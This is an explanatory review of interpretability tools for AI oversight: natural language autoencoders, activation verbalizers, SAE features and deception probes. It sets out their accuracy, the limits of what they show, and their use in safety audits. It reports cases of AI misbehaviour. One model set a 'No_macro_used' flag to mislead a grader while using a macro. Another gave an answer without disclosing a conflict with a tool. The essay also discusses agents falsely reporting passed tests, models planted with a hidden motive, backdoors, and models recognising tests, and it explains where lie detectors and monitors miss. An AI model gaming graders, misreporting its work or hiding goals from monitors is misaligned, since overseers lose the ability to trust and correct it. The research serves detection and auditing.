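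But readable text can still be false. Suppose a model has one state for planning a rhyme and another for remembering one. A verbalizer could consistently swap their names, and a reconstructor trained with it would learn the swapped names and rebuild both vectors perfectly. The preparation makes this less likely because the reconstructor begins as a model that reads English normally, but the training goal does not penalise the swap. The preparation also relies on Claude's guesses about what another model is thinking, which may be wrong.

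Real NLA texts contain many false claims, and the rate stays roughly flat through training. For one input about Korean historical records, the NLA text included a false claim that the input named a particular chronicle. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for recurring themes. They could check these claims only because they had the input text, and the error rate for claims about what the model is doing could be higher or lower.

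### Šekrst and Geld's argument

The philosophers' distinction between pointing to something and describing it correctly applies here. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, build an argument on it:

1. Training judges an NLA text only by how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.
2. To recover the activation, the reconstructor needs to know which activation it is. It doesn't need to know what the activation does.
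3. A single text can both identify an activation and make a claim about its role.
4. If the claim about its role is removed or replaced with a false one, the score changes only as far as the new wording moves the reconstructed vector.
5. A good score is therefore not evidence that the claim about its role is true.
6. Checking that claim requires a test whose result doesn't depend on the text, such as changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour.

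Their example is a state that is active around words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose the model is in fact softening bad news.

| Text | Identifies the state | Account of its role |
|---|---|---|
| Active on words like "sorry"; the model is softening bad news | Yes | True |
| Active on words like "sorry" | Yes | None |
| Active on words like "sorry"; the model is estimating the reader's social class | Yes | False |

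If the words after the semicolon barely affect the reconstruction, all three texts get nearly the same score. Removing the state could distinguish them, because only the first correctly implies that the model will then become blunter.

The conclusion follows, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree with it, since they treat NLA texts as hypotheses and check them in other ways. It is still unclear how often a text that gives a good reconstruction is also true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the input worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones.

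This could mean that the reconstructor partly separates truth from falsehood. Šekrst and Geld reply that it responds to closeness, and true claims about the input are usually the closest. For example, a false claim about a Korean chronicle still points towards Korean history. The experiment can't show which reading is right for claims about a state's role, because it tested only claims about the input. The effects were also noisy, so the reconstruction is only a weak check on any single claim, even one about the input.

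Šekrst and Geld add that NLAs are most attractive where independent checks are hardest to find, such as when a model hides its goals. Researchers can plant a goal in an experiment and see whether the text mentions it, but with a deployed model, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The word "faithful" can obscure this dispute. Šekrst and Geld call a text faithful if it correctly states the role an activation plays in producing the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges NLA texts claim by claim, but its test is whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and it explicitly excludes the later computation. A text could pass that test and still be wrong about what the model does with the information.

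### Checks that do not rely on the reconstruction score

In the best-known check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "had to grab it". Claude normally completes the couplet with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the NLA text mentioned a rabbit.

They edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two resulting vectors, they replaced the activation h at the line break with

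h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At an α of 0.5, the change is half as long as the activation itself. From that strength upwards, Claude no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the state at the line break influences the rhyme, which a reconstruction score couldn't show. It is weaker evidence that the state is a plan, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the new vector may simply make Claude more likely to write about mice. Šekrst and Geld argue similarly that changing the word selects a different region of the activation space, and that the evidence about the state's role comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction.

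In another experiment, the prompt asked Claude for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA text from the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered with the difference between the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they steered with a random vector. The edit only changed whether even numbers were rewarded or penalized, so unlike the "mouse" edit, it can't have worked just by promoting the word it inserted.

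They read this as evidence that the text captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might instead represent the instructions in the prompt or a tendency towards certain answers, and that the edit would then have the same effect. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Claude's public interface.

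Other checks used different evidence. When early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered English prompts in Russian, NLA texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. They have also used NLAs in safety audits to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested.

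Šekrst and Geld propose making such checks routine. An NLA's output would separate what identifies a state from what the state supposedly does. Researchers would then edit a claim about the state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would take less work than tracing a computation by hand, but failures would be hard to interpret, because even the rhyme edit worked only half the time and a true claim could easily fail.

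### Models trained to describe single features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained an explainer model to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, using only each feature's direction and no example passages. They inserted the direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a word and trained the explainer to reproduce the feature's Neuronpedia label. They then tested it on 1,550 features not seen in training. A language model rated how closely each new description matched the existing label, and a judge computed simulation scores.

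| Source of the descriptions | Match with existing labels (out of 100) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B (an earlier version), trained | 77 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with its activations aligned first | 74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70 | 0.41 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40 | 0.36 |
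| Existing labels | 100 | 0.43 |

The trained explainers did much better than copying the label of the nearest known feature, so they learned to do more than look up existing labels. Their descriptions had slightly higher simulation scores than the existing labels. This is possible because the labels contain errors, some of which average out over many examples.

In the table, Llama 3 8B explained another model's features as well as that model did itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from 64 to 74 when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a mapping between its activations and those of the model being explained. These results support a more limited claim than the researchers' conclusion that a model explains its own features better than another model can. Success seems to depend on how closely the explainer's internal directions resemble those of the model it describes, and a model's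 own directions are the closest match.

Both measures in the table concern only what makes a feature fire. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of interventions. In one task, the explainer had to predict whether swapping activations would change the model's answer, and what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen3 8B's predictions of its own results were exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5% for Qwen without training. The correct answer comes from running the intervention, so the explainer can't score well merely by writing something plausible.

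Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained Google's Gemma 3 models on a similar task. The output of their best model, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 48,000 examples, agreed with the existing labels on 52% to 56% of features sampled from the whole dictionary. Without this training, the same model's output agreed on fewer than 2%. The trained model also worked on another SAE for the same layer without further training.

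Meng and colleagues say that agreement with a label does not make a description correct, since the labels are themselves guesses from example passages. For one feature, the existing label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and their model wrote "forever". The new description was more accurate, because the feature's strongest activations were always on the word "forever". An explainer can also learn mistakes from its training labels. If they describe a feature for the token "coff" as "coffee", the explainer learns to repeat the error for similar directions.

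Some of their experiments suggest that the model really reads the direction. When they inserted two directions at once, one for exhaustion and one for deadlines, the model wrote "deadlines and exhaustion". Directions for love and coffee produced "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a label for each direction.

### Whether the text adds anything to the input

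A description of an activation can be accurate but redundant. If a model has just read about coffee, anyone who saw the input could guess that its activations concern coffee. The description is more valuable if it contains information that the input doesn't, which researchers call privileged information. To test for it, they compare the description with the answers of a model that sees only the input.

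Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on two older methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions, such as what a country's currency is, came from earlier evaluations of these methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also answered 64% correctly when given only the original text. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a method extracts information beyond what is in the input.

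The researchers then trained the target model on facts that the verbalizer did not know. They invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and asked the verbalizer about them from the target model's activations. In one version the attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with the person's name, in another they were shuffled, and in a third both the names and the attributes were made up. These are the results for the person's country:

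| Version | Input only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Attributes shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT probably achieved its high accuracy in the first row by guessing from the names, because its accuracy fell sharply when the names no longer helped. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the target model had learned the made-up facts but they may not have been readable from the activations the researchers used. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a simple probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

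The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave the verbalizer information about invented people whom the target model had never encountered. LIT then answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but none could have drawn on knowledge in the target model. The verbalizer's output was supposed to describe the target model, but it included information from the verbalizer itself.

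The same control has changed the interpretation of experiments in which models seem to report on themselves. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a task in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models' accuracy fell close to the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

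These studies did not test NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on most of their evaluations. They speculate that a verbalizer would add less of its own reasoning than such a model, because it receives a single vector rather than the whole text.

Tests with secret words come closer to answering the question for NLAs. Researchers train a model to give hints about a word without saying it, then check whether the word appears in the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for twelve such models, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

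The models' text contained hints about the secret word but not the word itself. The NLA could have inferred the word from those hints, as a good reader might get "moon" from a hint about tides. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the model with the secret. If both models read the same text, much of the text's contribution should cancel out. The NLA still recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved its results on unseen models.

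Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about activations, can also recover information that is missing from the input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluates them on tasks that require this. The oracles don't indicate how reliable their answers are. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that for free-form answers, the best guide to reliability is how often an oracle gives the same answer in twenty attempts. This measure has to be tuned on a few cases with known answers, and if an oracle made the same mistake every time, its answers would still appear reliable.

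Different methods also select different information from the same activation. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), monitors had to pick out the true account of an activation after reading either an NLA text or an oracle's answer to a general request. They did somewhat better with the NLA text, but the two descriptions shared only a minority of their concepts. A concept missing from one description may therefore still be present in the activation.

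## Which ability oversight needs

A description that is too rough for one kind of supervision may be good enough for another. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so supervisors may learn less from reading what they write. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of misbehaviour afterwards.

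Suppose a company's coding agent sometimes reports that its tests passed when they failed. The company might take on five tasks, each requiring different knowledge.

| Task | In the example | What the company has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known problem | Flag false reports like the 500 it has already collected | How often the detector is right on reports with known answers |
| Choose what to watch | Look for other lies, of which it has no examples | Which features respond to lying |
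| Investigate | Find out why the agent makes false reports | What the agent's internal states were about |
| Change the behaviour | Stop the false reports | What changing a feature does to the output |
| Rely on silence | Conclude from a month without alarms that the agent is honest | Whether the detector fires on nearly all lies, of every relevant kind |

### Detecting a known problem

With 500 labelled examples, the company can train a probe on some and measure its errors on the rest, without having to say what the probe's direction means.

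SAE features are meant to separate concepts that overlap in the raw activations, so probes might work better on them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested this on four kinds of lie, using activations from one model, Gemma 2 27B. The probes in the table below all read Gemma's state after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. Some were trained on a separate collection of lies and honest answers, and others on half of the test set. The scores are AUROC, where chance is 0.5.

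| Kind of lie | Other lies, raw activations | Other lies, SAE features | Same kind, raw activations | Same kind, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

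Switching from raw activations to SAE features changed the scores by at most 0.03. Training on the right kind of lie raised them by 0.08 to 0.46. For this task, suitable labelled examples matter far more than the choice between raw activations and features.

A probe with a high score may still detect something other than lying. In the last row, every lie is a denial, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting denials. Such a probe is acceptable if the responses it will monitor resemble the ones in the test. If honest denials are much more common in real use, the company will get more false alarms than the test results suggested.

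Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem at scale. A detector that fires on 1% of honest responses produces 10,000 false alarms per million honest responses. *Beyond Liars' Bench* leaves this problem to later work, but the company could measure the false-alarm rate with more labelled examples, again without describing the probe.

### Choosing what to watch without labelled examples

If the company has no examples of a behaviour, it can choose features by their descriptions. Shone and Dunlap tried something similar with the neurons of open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their automatic descriptions and J-lens readings of their outputs. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did. Classifiers trained on labelled examples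 usually did better still.

So what researchers know about neurons helps them choose, though this comparison doesn't show how much of the help comes from the descriptions and how much from the passages and output readings. Harmful text is also a favourable case, because instructions for making a weapon are usually recognisable. A lie can use the same words as an honest statement. Four of the features that DeLeeuw and colleagues found by searching labels for words such as "deception" did not fire during most of a model's lies.

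Another option is to create labelled examples by telling the model to lie, in the hope that a probe trained on them will also detect lies nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. In the instructed examples, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous examples, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether it had.

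| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% |

A probe trained without any spontaneous lies detected them almost as well as a probe trained on them. But Luikham reached 89% by training on the last token of the prompt and testing on the response, the combination that worked best on the spontaneous lies. A company without examples of such lies couldn't have known to choose that combination.

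More detailed classification didn't carry over from instructed to spontaneous responses. Luikham also trained a classifier on instructed responses to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. It correctly classified more than 99% of the honest spontaneous responses, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

This approach doesn't require a description of features, but someone still has to describe the behaviour well enough to produce realistic examples. If the agent's real lies differ from the lies it tells on request, the probe may miss the real ones.

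### Reading a model's states during an investigation

Investigators who don't yet know what is wrong can't choose a property for a probe to detect, so they need a description they can read. *LatentQA*, a paper on training models to answer questions about activations, points out that probes can capture only a limited range of behaviour when they output a number or a single token.

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic researchers read NLA texts, the short passages that a trained model writes about an activation. In one test, they asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

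According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA texts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. The texts mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude was still reading the problem, and it contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's result. The graph is good independent evidence of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the conclusion about Claude's intentions, which depends on deception being absent from the earlier NLA texts.

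In a different audit, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA texts described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although Claude had written nothing about misleading a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up with their odd-number experiment, but it involved a different model and task, so it can't confirm what Mythos Preview was doing.

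#### Whether a model recognises a test

Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and generated an NLA text for each. Another model read the texts and flagged the response if any of them indicated awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with this model on 97% of them.

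| Source of the responses | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The share was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, including the test of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

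The exact percentages depend on the decision to flag a response if a single text mentions a test. If one text in 1,000 contained a stray mention, and these errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be flagged by chance:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Errors of this kind should affect real conversations too, and the share there was much lower, so the difference between tests and ordinary use is better evidence than any single percentage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

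They also tried to change how strongly Claude recognised the tests. In six evaluations, they steered Claude towards or away from recognising a test, and the share of flagged responses rose or fell accordingly. In eleven evaluations, they had Claude rewrite the prompts to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same in each of these, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

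Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it may not be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same ways. The distinction matters to auditors if it affects what Claude does. They could weaken the state during a safety test and see whether Claude behaves worse. If it does, the test results are too optimistic, whatever the state represents. Otherwise, the state may have little to do with Claude's behavior in that test.

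#### Finding a planted motive

A benchmark with a known answer is a better measure of how much NLA texts help. Its target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason.

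An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Anthropic reports how often it succeeded without access to the training data:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With NLAs | 12% to 15% |
| Without NLAs, even with other interpretability tools | under 3% |

SAE features did not help. They showed the agent individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not that these were biases of reward models. In a typical successful run with NLAs, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found an NLA text describing this as a known bias of reward models.

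The NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the target and so already contained some information about them. The texts it wrote may therefore have come partly from that information rather than from the activation it was given. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters a great deal to someone who cites the text as evidence of what the target was computing at that moment.

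NLAs helped less with other parts of the audit. They did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. They also gave no advantage when the agent could search the documents used in the first stage of training, because it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. The results also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that named specific biases but never mentioned reward models.

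Neurons can also help an auditor. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model, one that had received further training, with the same neuron in the original. The finetuned models had several kinds of hidden behaviour, including backdoors, which appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The comparison helped identify the neurons behind the new behaviour, but it requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

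Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. A model that has forgotten the facts can get the same test score as one that merely fails to give them. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped them show how it is hidden.

### Changing what a model does

To change a behaviour, the company needs to know how altering a feature affects the output. A description of what triggers the feature may not help. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that the automatic description of the neuron that promotes "John" didn't mention the name. The company can use output descriptions to choose which features to try. If it already has a candidate, it can measure the effect directly, just as it can measure a probe's accuracy without describing the probe.

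Luikham's experiments show that the best way to detect a behaviour need not be the best way to change it. Luikham trained probes and also steered Llama with the average difference between its activations on deceptive and honest examples. The table compares the two kinds of example. Its last column gives the fabrication score (0 to 100) after steering towards deception on prompts that only gave the model an incentive to deceive. The score without steering was 6.

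| Examples | Accuracy of a probe on the other kind of deception | Fabrication score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 89% | 85 |
| Spontaneous | 98% | 46 |

The probe built from spontaneous examples transferred better, while the direction built from instructed examples steered more strongly. On the few prompts that had led to spontaneous fabrication, steering away from deception made 97% of responses honest with the instructed direction and 86% with the spontaneous direction, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The high figure for random directions suggests that some of these lies were easy to disrupt.

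The best token for finding a direction also differed between steering and detection. Steering worked best with directions taken from the last token of the prompt, but a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token was right only 53% of the time. One plausible reason is that the model hasn't written anything yet, and the same prompt can lead to either a lie or an honest answer. The comparison isn't exact, because the probe result comes from layer 35 and the steering used layers 19 to 32.

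A direction that works for detection can fail completely for control. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post on detecting backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone worried about an unknown backdoor wouldn't know the trigger.

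Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Before using an intervention, the company would therefore have to check whether the false reports have stopped and whether its agent still writes good code.

### What silence is worth

Suppose the company's detector has not fired for a month. Whether this is reassuring depends mainly on the detector's recall, here the share of lies on which it fires. (For a feature labelled "lies", this is the quantity that the tests of descriptions call precision, because there the label is used to predict the feature, while here the feature is used to detect the lies.)

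If p is the share of responses that are lies, r the detector's recall and f the share of honest responses on which it fires by mistake, the probability that a response is a lie when the detector stays silent is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that one response in 100 is a lie and the detector fires on 1% of honest responses:

| Recall | Lies among the responses with no alarm |
|---|---|
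| 95% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the company learns nothing from the silence, because one response in 100 was a lie to begin with.

Real probes can have recall this low. *Beyond Liars' Bench* trained a probe on 1,000 examples of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested it on cases where Mistral Small 3.1 falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. At the standard cut-off, the probe caught at most 1% of these lies. It caught between 91% and 99% of the model's false claims about itself, so a company that had tested it only on those claims would have badly overestimated its ability to catch the false denials.

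A detector with high recall can still miss the behavior oversight needs to catch. For example, a detector that fires on every false statement would miss an agent that leaves the failed tests out of its report.

NLA texts are also weak evidence when they mention nothing suspicious. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Some of Claude's responses stated outright that the situation might be a test, yet the NLA measure flagged fewer responses than a reader of Claude's own words would have. The main reason appears to be that the suspicion took up a small part of a long response. If 1% of the tokens would reveal something, 50 random tokens miss all of them about 60% of the time:

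0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Choosing better tokens may not solve this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no sign of the suspicion even in NLA texts for tokens right next to the words that expressed it.

Generating an NLA text for every token would take a lot of compute. Each text is about 500 tokens long, so a response of 10,000 tokens would need 5 million tokens of NLA text. Probes and SAEs need much less compute to run on everything a model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor. If so, reading the texts for more tokens wouldn't reveal it.

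An audit that finds nothing has the same weakness. If each audit has a 13% chance of success, ten independent audits of the model with the planted motive would all miss the motive about a quarter of the time. Real audits of one model would probably be less independent, since the same blind spot could affect all ten.

### Whether supervisors need to understand a detector

One argument against relying on unexplained probes is based on detectors that fail on a new kind of lie. A probe's test score measures how well it works on inputs like those in the test, but supervisors most need help when a model does something new. On this view, they have no reason to trust the probe in those cases unless they understand what it responds to.

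The Mistral result is strong evidence for the first part of this argument. On false denials of hazardous knowledge, the probe's AUROC was 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at a deeper one. This means that in about 87% of comparisons between a lie and an honest response, the probe gave the honest response the higher deception score. Reversing the probe's output would have produced a respectable detector, but only someone with labelled examples of these lies would have known to reverse it.

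More varied training data didn't fix the problem. Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together never gave the best result on any of the four test sets.

The usual reply is that people trust a description because of the same kind of test that leads them to trust a probe. They accept the label "coffee" after checking it on a sample of text, then find that the feature also fires on "coffin". Relying on that label for new inputs means extrapolating from a sample, just as relying on a probe's score does. The description may even make things worse if its plain wording makes people more confident than the tests justify.

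This reply is right that a description guarantees nothing, but supervisors can still use one to decide where to look for failures. If they suspected that the Mistral probe responds to invented details, they would expect it to miss false denials, which need not contain any, and could collect some to check. They could not work this out from the score alone. *Beyond Liars' Bench* offers a different explanation, that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. Supervisors could test that too, using other kinds of denial.

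Describing the lie can help in a similar way. Of the training sets compared, omissions gave the best results at both layers on false denials of hazardous knowledge. That makes sense if the model is withholding what it knows, although this explanation was proposed after seeing the result.

Supervisors can use probes and descriptions together, because a probe is a direction and an explainer can describe it as it would an SAE feature. The disagreement is about whether such a description helps people foresee failures, which an experiment could measure. One group would see only a detector's test score, another would also see its description, and both would predict which new kinds of lie the detector will miss. If the second group did no better, supervisors would have little reason to prefer a detector with a description.

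### Leads and testimony

The strongest case for using rough descriptions is in investigations, where they can serve as leads. A lead doesn't have to be reliable if it is quick to check. If one lead in ten is right and each check takes an hour, an investigator finds something about every ten hours. The NLA texts about Claude's unexpected answers in Russian were such leads, because investigators could confirm them against the faulty training examples.

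A lead remains a guess without an independent check. Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are hardest to find for hidden goals, which are one of the main reasons for building these tools.

This objection is serious, but a claim about a goal can be testable even if the goal can't be observed directly. If an auditor suspects that a model's goal is to please reward models, the auditor can predict that the model will show other known biases of reward models and test that prediction with ordinary prompts. Such tests are weaker against a model that hides its goal whenever it recognises a test. The auditor would then need evidence from changing the model's internal state, and a failed intervention could mean either that the claim is false or that the intervention was poorly chosen.

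Šekrst and Geld also fear that a regulator will treat an NLA text as testimony, and the lack of an incriminating text as proof of innocence. Anthropic's announcement describes NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself", and they cite news coverage that presented NLAs as revealing models' actual thoughts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

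The news coverage shows how journalists described the method, not how auditors or regulators use it, but the auditing benchmark gives some reason for concern. The benchmark counted a report as successful if it cited internal evidence in which the target labelled its own behaviour as a bias of reward models. An auditing agent could therefore succeed by passing on an NLA text without confirming it. The researchers knew the text was right because they had planted the motive, but in an audit of a released model, the same report would contain an unconfirmed claim.

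The benchmark also can't show how often NLAs lead auditors to accuse a model with no hidden motive, because its target always has one. Running the same agent on ordinary models would measure this. Until someone does, a success rate of 12% to 15% shows that NLAs can produce true leads, but not how likely a new lead is to be true.

Šekrst and Geld propose that the standard of evidence should rise with the harm an error would cause. An investigator deciding where to look next could use an untested claim if it came with an error rate and was labeled a hypothesis. In an audit, a claim about what a state does would have to pass an intervention test before entering the record. For claims that nobody can check, they would report the error rate of the checkable claims as a minimum. The true rate for the uncheckable claims could be lower, but a reader would have no grounds for assuming so.
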